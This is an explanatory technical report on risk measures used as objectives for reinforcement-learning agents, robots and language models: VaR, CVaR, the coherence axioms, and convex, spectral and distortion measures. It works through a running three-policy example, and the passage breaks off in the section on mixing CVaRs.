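# Choosing a risk measure for an AI agent's objective: coherent, spectral and distortion measures

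## What does it mean to give an agent a risk measure as its objective?

Reinforcement learning is a way to build an agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the same policy can earn a lot on one run and very little on the next. To compare two policies, we must first reduce each one's spread of outcomes to a single number, usually the average. A risk measure is any rule for doing this, including the average, and most of the interesting ones give bad outcomes more weight than the average does. Banks and insurers have long used risk measures to judge how much money they could lose. Researchers now use them as objectives for robots, driving agents and language models.

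Good outcomes cancel bad ones in an average, so an agent that maximises average reward may accept a serious risk. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, built a small driving task in which a short route to the target crosses three hazardous cells. An agent that maximised average reward took the short route because its average reward was higher than the safe detour's, even though about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The same problem arises with language models. Developers commonly fine-tune them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers, and the objective is the expected score. Some developers add a limit on expected harmfulness, but Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that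 very safe answers can offset harmful ones in that expectation. A model can therefore meet the limit and still give rare but severely harmful answers.

Judging actions only by their worst possible outcome also causes problems. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone observe that an autonomous car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. They treat the average and the worst case as two ends of a range and look for sensible risk measures in between. A designer could instead keep the average and edit the rewards, for example by making the penalty for a crash ten times as large. Majumdar and Pavone warn that this can quickly turn into "cost function hacking", and that careless editing can make the robot behave irrationally. A risk measure changes how the agent weighs possible outcomes without changing their rewards.

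### Returns and their distribution

The return, written Z, is the total reward from one episode, meaning one complete run of the task. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up; nothing below depends on that.) Z is random, and its distribution consists of the possible returns and their probabilities. Each policy produces a distribution of returns, so the designer has to decide what makes one distribution better than another. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025), the designer picks a function that assigns a number to every distribution of returns, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest number. If the function is the average, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is some other risk measure, the number is the policy's risk-adjusted value, V.

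Sign conventions differ across this literature, which causes confusion. In this report, Z is a return, so higher is better, and a smaller risk level α means a more risk-averse agent. Work in finance often uses the loss L = −Z, where higher is worse. If ρ measures the risk of a loss, the agent's value is V(Z) = −ρ(−Z). The meaning of α can also be reversed. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses α to refer to the worst 100(1−α)% of losses, so a level of 0.95 there corresponds to 0.05 here.

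Three policies will serve as the running example:

- Policy A pays 60 for certain.
- Policy B pays 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.
- Policy C pays 110 with probability 0.99 and −500 otherwise.

The averages for A, B and C are 60, 90 and 103.9. C's average is 0.99 × 110 − 0.01 × 500. An agent that maximises the average picks C and accepts a 1% chance of losing 500. An agent that maximises the worst case compares 60, 0 and −500, and picks A.

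To get between those two answers it helps to line the outcomes up in order. Imagine 1,000 episodes of one policy, sorted from worst to best. The quantile function gives the return at each rank u in that line, with u = 0 at the worst end and u = 1 at the best. Formally it is the smallest return z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least u:

F⁻¹(u) = min{z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ u}

The quantile function for A is 60 at every rank. For B it is 0 up to rank 0.1 and 100 above that. For C it is −500 up to rank 0.01 and 110 above that. Giving every rank equal weight produces the ordinary average.

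### VaR and CVaR

Value at risk, or VaR, at level α is the return at rank α. At α = 0.05 it is 60 for A, 0 for B and 110 for C, so an agent that maximises VaR at 0.05 picks C. The −500 outcome doesn't affect C's score, because it lies below rank 0.01 and VaR at 0.05 depends only on the return at rank 0.05. C would still score 110 if it could lose 500,000 instead of 500.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, trace this defect to what VaR measures, which in their terms is the minimum loss in the worst few per cent of cases. They found it strange that this was what people in financial risk management most often asked about, and argued that it is more natural to ask about the *expected* loss in those cases. That quantity is commonly called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR).

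CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. In terms of the quantile function:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

Every rank from 0 to α gets the same weight, 1/α, and every rank above α gets none. The measure is the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards 0.

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 episodes, the worst tenth is 100 episodes. For A, all 100 return 60, so its CVaR is 60. B fails in about 100 episodes, which fill the worst tenth, so its CVaR is 0. C fails in about 10, so its worst 100 episodes contain 10 that return −500 and 90 that return 110. Their average, which is C's CVaR, is (−5,000 + 9,900)/100 = 49. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 therefore picks A.

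At α = 0.01 the worst hundredth is 10 episodes. All 10 of C's pay −500, so the values become 60, 0 and −500.

Papers often write CVaR as the average of all returns at or below VaR, E[Z | Z ≤ VaR_α(Z)], which gives the wrong answer for C. *Return Capping* (2025) correctly limits this formula to continuous distributions. Liu and colleagues give it without that condition, although the formula they actually optimise is a different one and holds in general. For C at α = 0.1, VaR is 110 and every possible return is at or below 110, so the formula averages all of the episodes instead of the worst tenth and gives the plain average, 103.9. Acerbi and Tasche correct for this by subtracting the contribution of the extra 90%, which is 110 × (1 − 0.1) = 99, and dividing the remaining 4.9 by 0.1, which gives 49 again. Rare failures produce distributions like C's, with probability concentrated on particular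 values, so an implementer who copies the simpler formula can end up with the plain average instead of the tail average.

Lumpiness also makes VaR sensitive to small changes in α. When α rises from 0.01 to 0.011, C's VaR jumps from −500 to 110, while its CVaR moves from −500 to about −445. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, a companion paper by Acerbi and Tasche, shows that for any distribution, a small change in the level does not change expected shortfall dramatically.

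### Where the choice flips

An equivalent formula makes it easy to see how the agent's choice depends on α. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, write CVaR as the return at rank α minus the average shortfall below that return, divided by α. C falls short of 110 by 610, with probability 0.01, so its average shortfall is 6.1. For any α above 0.01, then,

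CVaR_α(C) = 110 − 6.1/α

At α = 0.1, C's CVaR is 110 − 61 = 49, as before. C ties with A when 110 − 6.1/α = 60, which gives α = 0.122. A has the highest CVaR of the three below that level, and C has the highest above it.

B never has the highest CVaR. When α is 0.1 or less, B's CVaR is 0 and A's is 60. When α is above 0.1, B's CVaR is 100 − 10/α, which is always lower than C's. B's CVaR overtakes A's at α = 0.25, but C's is already much higher than both.

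| Objective | A | B | C | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (CVaR at α = 1) | 60 | 90 | 103.9 | C |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 60 | 80 | 97.8 | C |
| CVaR at α = 0.25 | 60 | 60 | 85.6 | C |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 60 | 0 | 49 | A |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 60 | 0 | −12 | A |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 60 | 0 | −500 | A |
| Worst case | 60 | 0 | −500 | A |
| VaR at α = 0.05 | 60 | 0 | 110 | C |

A small change in α can reverse the agent's choice. At α = 0.12, C is worth 59.2, so the agent takes the safe 60. At α = 0.13, C is worth 63.1, so the agent accepts the 1% chance of −500. Few designers could say which of those two levels they meant. The switching point also depends on the stakes. It is α = 0.122 here, but would be 0.222 if C's bad outcome were −1,000.

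CVaR puts no weight on outcomes above rank α, so improving them doesn't change its value. If B's good outcome rises from 100 to 1,000, its average rises to 900, but its CVaR at 0.1 is still 0 and the agent still picks A. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, count this among CVaR's major drawbacks because it can lead to needlessly poor policies.

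The second blind spot is inside the tail. Bourigault and colleagues prove, for returns on a fixed grid of values, that when the chance of anything short of the best return is smaller than α, CVaR moves exactly with the average. The worst fraction α of episodes then includes every failure plus some successes, so the failures count only through their average shortfall from the best return. For example, a variant of C that returns 110 with probability 0.95 and −12 otherwise has an average shortfall of 0.05 × 122 = 6.1, the same as C's. The two policies therefore have the same average, and the same CVaR at every level from 0.05 up. A designer who regards −12 as a nuisance and −500 as a disaster has to set α below 0.05 for CVaR to distinguish the two policies.

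All of these calculations also assume that the probabilities are known. In the driving task, Löhr and colleagues tested an agent that optimised CVaR using its best estimate of the crash probability. As long as its data contained no crash, that estimate was zero, and the agent drove straight into the hazard. Something similar could easily happen with C, because fifty trial episodes have about a 60% chance of containing no failure, and an agent that relied on such a record would value C at 110 for every α.

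### Two separate choices

A designer who gives an agent a risk measure chooses both a family of measures (VaR, CVaR, or another family that spreads its weight over the ranks differently) and a risk level within that family. Discussions of "how risk-averse" an agent should be tend to treat these as one decision. In the table, VaR and CVaR lead to opposite choices at the same level of 0.05, so a level means little until the designer has specified the family.

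Changing the level can't always make up for the wrong family, either. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use an objective that passes every return through an exponential function before averaging:

V(Z) = (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)]

Here β sets the agent's attitude to risk. Negative values make the agent risk-averse, and the size of β has to suit the units of the reward, which is not true of α. With β = −0.01, the three policies have values of 60, 84.1 and −59.5, so the agent picks B. This choice is reasonable because B's average reward is far higher than A's and its worst outcome is a reward of zero. However, no value of α will make an agent that maximises CVaR choose B. The axioms for risk measures are meant to settle which families deserve consideration.

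## Which axioms should an agent's risk measure satisfy?

An axiom is a condition that a risk measure must meet for every possible return, whatever the task. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four axioms for financial risk and called a measure coherent if it satisfies all of them. In finance, the risk ρ(L) of a loss L is usually the amount of capital that a firm must hold before its supervisor accepts the position. The axioms describe how a sensible capital requirement behaves. An agent holds no capital, so a designer needs to reconsider whether each axiom is appropriate before relying on it.

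### The four coherence axioms

Finance papers mostly state the axioms for losses. The form for returns follows from V(Z) = −ρ(−Z). In the table, c is any fixed amount and λ is any non-negative number.

| Axiom | For losses | For returns |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L ≤ L′ in every outcome, ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L′) | If Z ≥ Z′ in every outcome, V(Z) ≥ V(Z′) |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | V(Z + c) = V(Z) + c |
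| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λL) = λρ(L) | V(λZ) = λV(Z) |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L + L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′) | V(Z + Z′) ≥ V(Z) + V(Z′) |

Changing the sign reverses the last inequality, so a subadditive risk gives a superadditive value. For the same reason, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a survey that works with returns, uses concave measures where most of the finance literature uses convex ones.

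Monotonicity means an agent never prefers a policy that costs at least as much as the alternative in every outcome. A very popular measure in robotics, the average cost plus a multiple β of the variance, violates this axiom. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers that face four equally likely disturbances. The first costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. With β = 1, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375. The robot minimises the score, so it picks the second controller, even though that controller never costs less and sometimes costs more. Raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 adds 0.25 to the average but takes 0.5625 off the variance, because variance penalises costs below the average as well as those above it.

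Policy B from the running example (100 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0) has the same problem. Its average is 90 and its variance is 900. If β is above 0.1, an agent that maximises the average minus β times the variance prefers a certain 0 to policy B, even though B never earns less than 0.

Translation invariance means that adding the same bonus to every option doesn't change the agent's choices. Positive homogeneity means that multiplying every return by the same positive factor doesn't change them either, so an agent that prefers A to C must still prefer A when all returns are ten times as large. Setting the factor λ to 0 in positive homogeneity gives V(0) = 0, and translation invariance then makes a certain return of 60 worth exactly 60.

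Subadditivity concerns two tasks whose returns add up. The pair must be worth at least as much as the two tasks valued separately, since a good result on one can make up for a bad result on the other. VaR satisfies the first three axioms and fails this one. Take α = 0.015. A single copy of policy C (110 with probability 0.99, otherwise −500) fails less often than that, so its VaR is 110. Now run two independent copies and add the returns:

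- Both succeed with probability 0.9801, for a total of 220.
- Exactly one fails with probability 0.0198, for a total of −390.
- Both fail with probability 0.0001, for a total of −1,000.

The chance of at least one failure is 1.99%, which is above 1.5%, so the pair's VaR is −390. Subadditivity requires the pair's VaR to be at least 220. CVaR at the same level is about −297 for one copy and about −394 for the independent pair, which meets the requirement because −394 is above twice −297.

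A designer who uses VaR to approve robots one at a time would therefore prefer C to A for each of them, but VaR rates the resulting pair far below two copies of A, which earn 120 for certain. Acerbi and Tasche make this argument about a bank with several branches. If the supervisor sets each branch's capital by that branch's own risk, the total may be inadequate for the whole bank, because without subadditivity the bank's risk could be much bigger than the sum of the branches' risks. They conclude that any sensible set of axioms must require subadditivity.

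That goes a little far, since Majumdar and Pavone accept that a limit on the probability of a bad event, which is closely related to VaR, suits yes-or-no events such as collisions. If a designer cares only whether any robot crashes, two robots are riskier than one, and a VaR of −390 reflects that correctly. But the designer still can't assume that robots approved one by one are acceptable together.

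### Six axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone argue that a robot's risk measure should satisfy the four coherence axioms, law invariance and comonotone additivity. Law invariance requires V(Z) = V(Z′) whenever Z and Z′ have the same distribution, even if different events produce the bad outcomes. Comonotone additivity requires V(Z + Z′) = V(Z) + V(Z′) whenever Z and Z′ are comonotone (they rise and fall together, so neither hedges the other). *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains why comonotone additivity belongs with subadditivity: under both axioms, the combined risk can be lower than the sum of the separate risks when there is diversification, but not when there is none.

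To motivate the axioms, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency. Before an owner may deploy a robot, the agency demands a deposit large enough to cover the costs that the robot might cause, such as repairs after an accident. The deposit is the robot's risk, and the six axioms become rules for a reasonable official:

- If one car costs less than another in sunshine and in rain, its deposit must not be larger (monotonicity).
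- A known extra charge adds exactly that amount to the deposit (translation invariance).
- Restating all costs in another currency restates the deposit too (positive homogeneity).
- Two robots together need no more than their two separate deposits, because one may make up for the other's failure (subadditivity).
- They get no discount if they always do badly at the same time (comonotone additivity).
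- A robot that costs 1 on heads and 10 on tails needs the same deposit as one that costs 10 on heads and 1 on tails (law invariance).

The agency is a teaching device, since in practice the robot's own software would assess the risk. Majumdar and Pavone did hope that robotics would converge on a standard, as banking had begun to. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international guidelines for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk. Coherent measures have since become common in robotics, and the review *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) treats them as a prominent class for planning, control and verification.

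The next table shows which axioms the common measures fail. Semi-deviation counts only the deviations on the bad side of the average, and the entropic measure is the exponential formula from the running example.

| Measure | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|
| Average, worst case, CVaR | None |
| VaR | Subadditivity |
| Average with semi-deviation | Comonotone additivity |
| Entropic measure | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
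| Average with variance | Monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |

The last row corrects Majumdar and Pavone, who list law invariance as the only axiom that the mean-variance measure satisfies. The measure is also translation invariant, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

In their counterexample to VaR, one option costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. VaR at level 0.3 is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so the robot picks the option that has a one-in-five chance of costing ten billion. This is absurd, but the example doesn't add two tasks together, so it isn't obvious what it has to do with subadditivity, the only one of the six axioms that VaR fails.

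Subadditivity and law invariance together imply that policy C is worth at most its average return, 103.9. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes, and C returns −500 in one of them and 110 in the rest. Imagine 100 copies of C, each of which fails in a different outcome. Exactly one copy fails in every outcome, so the total return is always 99 × 110 − 500 = 10,390. Because this total is certain, its value is also 10,390. All the copies have the same distribution, so law invariance gives them the same value. By subadditivity, the total is worth at least 100 times that value, so C is worth at most 10,390 / 100 = 103.9.

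The same argument shows that, for any return with finitely many equally likely outcomes, a measure that satisfies these axioms never values a policy above its average. VaR valued C at 110. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, the average cost of the second option is about two billion, and any measure that satisfies the six axioms must assign it a risk at least that high. Subadditivity matters even to a designer with one robot and one task because, together with law invariance, it rules out measures that are unaffected by a disaster in the tail.

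### The worst average over a set of distributions

The four coherence axioms lead to a formula. When there are finitely many outcomes, a measure is coherent exactly when there is a set 𝒬 of probability distributions over the outcomes for which

V(Z) = min E_Q[Z], taken over all Q in 𝒬

Here E_Q[Z] is the average return if the outcomes have the probabilities in Q. To value a policy, the agent calculates the policy's average return under every distribution in 𝒬 and keeps the lowest. The set 𝒬 is called the risk envelope, and Artzner and colleagues call its members generalised scenarios. In *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006) trace the result to Huber, who proved it in 1981 in a different context.

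One half of the proof is short. Every average rises when returns rise, shifts with a fixed bonus and scales with a common positive factor, and the lowest of several averages has the same three properties. It is also superadditive, because the lowest average of Z + Z′ must use one distribution for both returns, while the separate minimums can each use the distribution that is worst for that return.

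The other half starts from a coherent V. Homogeneity and superadditivity make V a concave function of the returns, and a homogeneous concave function is the minimum of the linear functions that lie on or above it. Each of these linear functions is a weighted sum of the returns. Monotonicity keeps the weights from being negative and translation invariance makes them add up to 1, so each set of weights is a probability distribution.

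For CVaR at level α, the envelope contains every distribution in which each outcome's probability is at most 1/α times its original value, or ten times at α = 0.1. The worst such distribution for C raises the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.1. The average is then 0.9 × 110 − 0.1 × 500 = 49, the same as the CVaR calculated earlier.

So 49 is both the average return over C's worst tenth of episodes if the agent's model is right, and the lowest average return C could have if the model understates the chance of failure by a factor of up to ten. This guarantee is useful for a robot trained in simulation, because the probabilities in the real world will be different. It also carries over to agents that act over many steps. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Chow and colleagues with showing that maximising CVaR is equivalent to guarding against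 multiplicative changes in the probabilities of what happens next.

But an agent can't use the same margin for both purposes at once. If C's true failure probability is 0.02, its average return is 97.8, well above the guaranteed 49, but the average of its worst tenth is −12 instead of the 49 the agent had counted on. A designer who wants protection against bad luck under a wrong model needs two margins. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides them by applying one coherent measure to the outcomes and another to the uncertainty about the model.

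CVaR also cannot give weight to an outcome that the agent assigns probability zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. Löhr and colleagues' CVaR agent had seen no crash, so it assigned crashes probability zero and drove into the hazard. Changing α or using another law-invariant measure would not have helped. Two policies that differ only in outcomes of probability zero have the same distribution, so any law-invariant measure assigns them the same risk.

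Coherence alone doesn't have this consequence. Föllmer and Weber (2015) point out in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that the general theory doesn't have to start from a probability model, and that the distributions in the set can act as stress tests. A designer could specify two models of C, one in which it never fails and one in which it fails 5% of the time. The worse of the two averages is 110 − 0.05 × 610 = 79.5, even if the agent has never seen a failure. This measure is coherent but not law-invariant with respect to the agent's own estimate. A designer who worries mainly about failures missing from the data has good reason to give up Majumdar and Pavone's sixth axiom and keep the first four.

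### Convex and entropic measures

Positive homogeneity has had critics from the beginning. Under it, a supervisor who accepts a position must accept a million copies of the same position, a consequence that Föllmer and Weber call questionable. Three groups of researchers independently proposed dropping the axiom. A convex risk measure keeps monotonicity and translation invariance, and replaces the other two axioms with a condition on mixtures. For any share w between 0 and 1,

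ρ(wL + (1 − w)L′) ≤ wρ(L) + (1 − w)ρ(L′)

Convexity requires that the risk of splitting a fixed stake between two gambles be no greater than the weighted average of their separate risks. Every coherent measure is convex, and a convex risk measure that is also positively homogeneous is coherent.

The representation changes as well. In place of a set of distributions that are simply in or out, each distribution has a penalty:

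V(Z) = min over Q of { E_Q[Z] + penalty(Q) }

Distributions that the designer finds implausible get a large penalty, so they affect the value only if the average under them is very bad. A coherent measure is the special case in which every penalty is either zero or infinite.

The best-known example is the entropic measure with a negative β, under which the agent chose policy B earlier. Its penalty is 1/|β| times the relative entropy between Q and the agent's own distribution P, which measures how far Q is from P. With β = −0.01, the policy fails about 82% of the time in the worst-case distribution for C. The average return there is about −389, and the penalty adds back about 330, which gives the −59.5 found earlier. CVaR at 0.1 caps the worst-case failure probability for C at 10%, but the entropic measure has no such cap, and a loss as large as 500 pushes that probability much higher.

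Without homogeneity, the agent's choice can depend on the scale of the rewards. If all the returns are divided by ten and β stays the same, C is worth about 10.2, B about 9.0 and A exactly 6, so the agent switches from B to C. The measure also values repeated risks differently depending on whether they are independent. Two independent copies of C are worth exactly twice one copy, about −119. Two copies that always fail together are worth about −540, because the agent loses 1,000 when they fail.

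Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021), in *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, weaken the axioms further. They require only that risk grows at least in proportion to the size of the loss, so ρ(λL) ≥ λρ(L) for λ above 1. Measures that satisfy this are called star-shaped, and they include every convex measure and also VaR. One of their reasons for weakening the axioms is that some ordinary ways of making a decision don't preserve convexity. Suppose each member of a board proposes a convex measure and the board adopts the median of their assessments, so that no outlier can dominate. The result is star-shaped but typically not convex. Designers who settled a disagreement about a robot's risk this way would usually lose subadditivity without noticing.

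### From a bank's capital to an agent's reward

Monotonicity is the easiest axiom to carry over from banks to agents, since it assumes only that more reward is better. Translation invariance and positive homogeneity are harder to justify. Majumdar and Pavone's interpretation of the axioms assumes that all costs are in money, which they contrast with the more abstract costs that engineers often use, such as the squared distance from a target position. The score that a reward model gives a language model's answer isn't money either, so it can't be set aside to pay for damage.

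Another argument for translation invariance doesn't involve money. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers learns how much better one answer is than another, so the zero of its scale is arbitrary and shouldn't affect the agent's choices. Translation invariance protects only against a constant added to the whole episode. A constant added at every step raises the total reward of long episodes more than that of short ones, and can change what the agent does under any measure, including the plain average.

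The matching argument for positive homogeneity is weaker. Majumdar and Pavone defend the axiom by treating scaling as a mere change of units, but a designer who uses the entropic measure and switches from dollars to cents can divide β by 100 and keep the same choices. The axiom makes the much stronger requirement that the agent rank its options the same way when the stakes themselves are scaled.

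Even translation invariance can be wrong for an agent. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each fair bet and has to stop at zero. They define risk as the chance of going bankrupt within a given number of bets. A gambler who starts with $1 has about a 75% chance of going bankrupt within ten bets, yet the variance of the winnings is only about 4.2, because the gambler can lose only one dollar. A gambler who starts with $11 can't go bankrupt within ten bets, yet the variance is 10.

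CVaR of the winnings also ranks the two starting points in the wrong order at small α, because the poorer gambler can lose only $1 and the richer one can lose $10. Adding the starting money to the return corrects the ranking. But translation invariance means that the money an agent already has never changes which bet it prefers, and it should when the agent is close to ruin. Di Castro and colleagues conclude that an agent's risk function need not be coherent. A designer could instead keep a coherent measure and add a bankruptcy penalty to the reward, which is simpler when the designer knows in advance which outcomes count as ruin.

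Subadditivity assumes that tasks can be run either separately or together. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that this makes sense for low-level control. They give the example of a humanoid robot whose cost has two parts, one for leaning away from the vertical and one for looking away from a target. The robot can't balance in one run and direct its gaze in another, so it isn't clear what the sum of the two separate risks refers to. They leave open whether such tasks need different axioms in place of subadditivity and comonotone additivity. The argument with 100 copies of C is a partial answer, because the copies are hypothetical and serve only to constrain the value of a single return, which a designer may want even if the task can't be split.

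Another difficulty is that an agent, unlike a portfolio, acts, so separable tasks given to the same agent can compete for its attention as well as hedge each other. Castagnoli and colleagues study a decision-maker who can act to make bad scenarios less likely, and show that the resulting risk measure need not be convex, even if the assessment of each course of action is. Suppose a robot can fully prevent a fire or a flood but can only be in one place. It loses nothing if it faces either hazard alone, but if it faces both, it has to leave one unattended, so the risk of facing both is greater than the sum of the separate risks.

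Dhaene and colleagues argue against subadditivity even in insurance. They show that a subadditive rule, which lets two companies hold less capital after a merger than they held separately, can let them hold too little. In their example, each company's loss is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the first company's loss is above 0.9, the second has the same loss; otherwise the second's loss is unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. CVaR at α = 0.15 requires capital of 0.925 from each company, or 1.85 in total, but only 1.8 after a merger. The average uncovered loss rises from about 0.0056 to 0.01, because the largest losses occur together and there is less capital to cover them.

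They also prove that, in general, if there is any chance that both companies' losses exceed their capital at once, a rule that never lets a merger increase the uncovered loss must require at least as much capital from the merged company as from the two separately. For such companies, a subadditive rule can meet that standard only by giving the merged company no discount.

The same paper contains part of the reply. Because capital is expensive, Dhaene and colleagues propose a compromise called the regulator's condition, which requires that the average uncovered loss plus a fraction ε of the capital not rise after a merger. With ε = 0.15, the total in the example falls from about 0.283 to 0.28, so the merger meets the condition. They prove that every merger meets it under any subadditive rule that requires at least as much capital as VaR at level ε, such as CVaR at that level. The same is true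 under VaR itself, which is the cheapest such requirement. They add that no "best set of axioms" exists, and that the word "coherent" is misleading if it suggests that every other measure is inadequate.

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) takes the case for VaR further. Defenders of subadditivity often warn that without it, a bank could reduce its capital requirement by breaking itself up. The paper answers that with it, banks have an incentive to merge until they are too big to fail, so incentives don't decide the question either way. It also cites a proof that VaR is subadditive far enough out in the tail when extreme losses follow a power law. Policy C's failures all produce the same loss, so the proof doesn't cover it, and VaR went wrong on it at a level of 1.5%. Agents whose failures are rare and all-or-nothing are more like C than like a stock portfolio.

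How much this dispute matters for agents depends on what the risk measure is used for. An agent that uses CVaR to choose between policies holds no reserve that a merger could shrink. The Robot Certification Agency, however, would face the same problem as insurers. Under its fourth rule, the owner of two fleets may pay a smaller deposit than two separate owners would. If both fleets fail on the same day, that deposit may leave more of the damage uncovered than two separate deposits would.

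Coinciding failures are also the main difficulty with law invariance. Suppose a warehouse already runs one robot on policy C and is choosing a second. One candidate runs different software and fails independently. The other shares a bug with the first robot and fails exactly when it does. The two candidates' returns have the same distribution, so a law-invariant measure applied to each return alone assigns both the same risk. The warehouse's chance of losing 1,000 is 0.01% with the first candidate and 1% with the second.

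Measuring the warehouse's total return can fix this, depending on the measure. At α = 0.015, CVaR is about −394 for the independent pair and about −593 for the pair with the shared bug, so the agent picks the independent robot. At α = 0.1, CVaR is exactly 98 for both pairs, because it depends only on the average once the tail includes every failure. Subadditivity forbids a penalty for hedging but doesn't require a reward. For the agent to prefer the independent robot at that level, the designer needs a measure that gives the very worst episodes more weight than the rest of the tail.

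## How are coherent, spectral and distortion measures related?

CVaR gives every episode in the worst fraction α the same weight, which is why it rates the warehouse's two candidate robots equally at α = 0.1. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, removed this restriction by letting the weight vary with rank. His spectral measure of a return Z is

V(Z) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) φ(u) du

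The spectrum φ(u) is the weight on the return at rank u. For the average, φ(u) = 1 at every rank. For CVaR, φ(u) = 1/α up to rank α and 0 above it.

### Three conditions on the spectrum

Acerbi proved that a measure of this form is coherent exactly when φ meets three conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It never rises from the worst rank to the best.
- Its total over all ranks is 1.

Each condition is needed for one of the axioms. If the total weight were 0.9, a guaranteed bonus of 10 would add only 9 to the value, which would break translation invariance. If φ were negative over a range of ranks, a small improvement in the returns at those ranks would lower the value, which would break monotonicity.

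The condition that φ never rises protects subadditivity, and Acerbi's proof shows how. Take four equally likely events and two tasks, X and Y:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Y | 0 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| X + Y | 0 | 30 | 40 | 80 |

Sorted separately, X and Y each return 10 at the second-worst rank, a total of 20. At the third-worst rank they return 30 and 20, a total of 50. The combined task returns 30 and 40 at those ranks, because each task does better in the event where the other does worse. This hedging moves 10 units of return from the better rank to the worse one. If the better rank had more weight, the combined task would be worth less than X and Y valued separately.

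In Acerbi's summary, "a measure is coherent if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases". VaR puts all its weight on the single rank α and none on the worse cases ranked below it, which he considers about as far as possible from a falling spectrum.

*Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (2025) shows exactly when a spectral measure of a combination equals the sum of the measures of its parts. The condition depends on where the spectrum is flat, because moving return between ranks of equal weight doesn't change the measure.

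A spectral measure is easy to calculate from a sample. The designer sorts the episodes from worst to best, multiplies each return by its weight and adds up the products. Acerbi shows that the resulting measure is coherent for any number of episodes, as long as the weights meet the same three conditions.

### The distortion function

The same information can come as a running total. Let g(u) be the total weight on ranks from 0 to u. A distortion measure starts from g, which can be any function that rises (or stays level) from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1, and uses it in place of the cumulative probability:

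V(Z) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) dg(u)

With a finite number of outcomes, this means sorting them from worst to best and giving each one a weight equal to the rise in g over the ranks it occupies. Policy C (110 with probability 0.99, otherwise −500) fails in the worst hundredth of ranks, so

V(C) = −500 g(0.01) + 110 (1 − g(0.01))

For CVaR at 0.1, g(u) is 10u for ranks up to 0.1 and 1 for higher ranks. The failure's weight is therefore 0.1, and C is worth 49, as before.

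φ is the slope of g wherever g has one. Since g never falls and ends at 1, φ is never negative and the weights total 1, so every distortion measure meets two of Acerbi's conditions. The remaining condition is that the slope never rises, which means that g is concave. A distortion measure is therefore coherent exactly when g is concave, a result that *Systemic Risk* (2019) credits to Wirch and Hardy. VaR's g jumps from 0 to 1 at rank α and has no slope there, but the four-event argument still shows that VaR is not coherent, because the argument uses only how much g rises over each block of ranks.

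A concave g has a spectrum unless it jumps. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) notes that a concave g can jump only at rank 0. Such a jump puts weight on the single worst outcome, which no ordinary function φ can do. The extreme example is the worst-case measure, where g equals 1 at every rank above 0. It is still convenient to count this measure as spectral, as the limit of CVaR when α shrinks to 0.

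Confusing sign conventions can reverse an agent's attitude to risk. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) requires a convex distortion function because it sorts losses from smallest to largest, and larger losses must get more weight. In code that sorts returns from worst to best, a convex function would instead give more weight to the best returns and make the agent risk-seeking. With CVaR at 0.1, for example, the agent would maximise the average of its best tenth of episodes and would value C at 110.

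### Mixing CVaRs

Any falling spectrum is a stack of CVaR spectra. Wherever φ drops by an amount d at rank α, the stack contains CVaR at level α with weight α × d, and these weights add up to 1. A smooth spectrum has infinitely many tiny drops, so the sum becomes an integral:

V(Z) = ∫ CVaR_α(Z) μ(dα)

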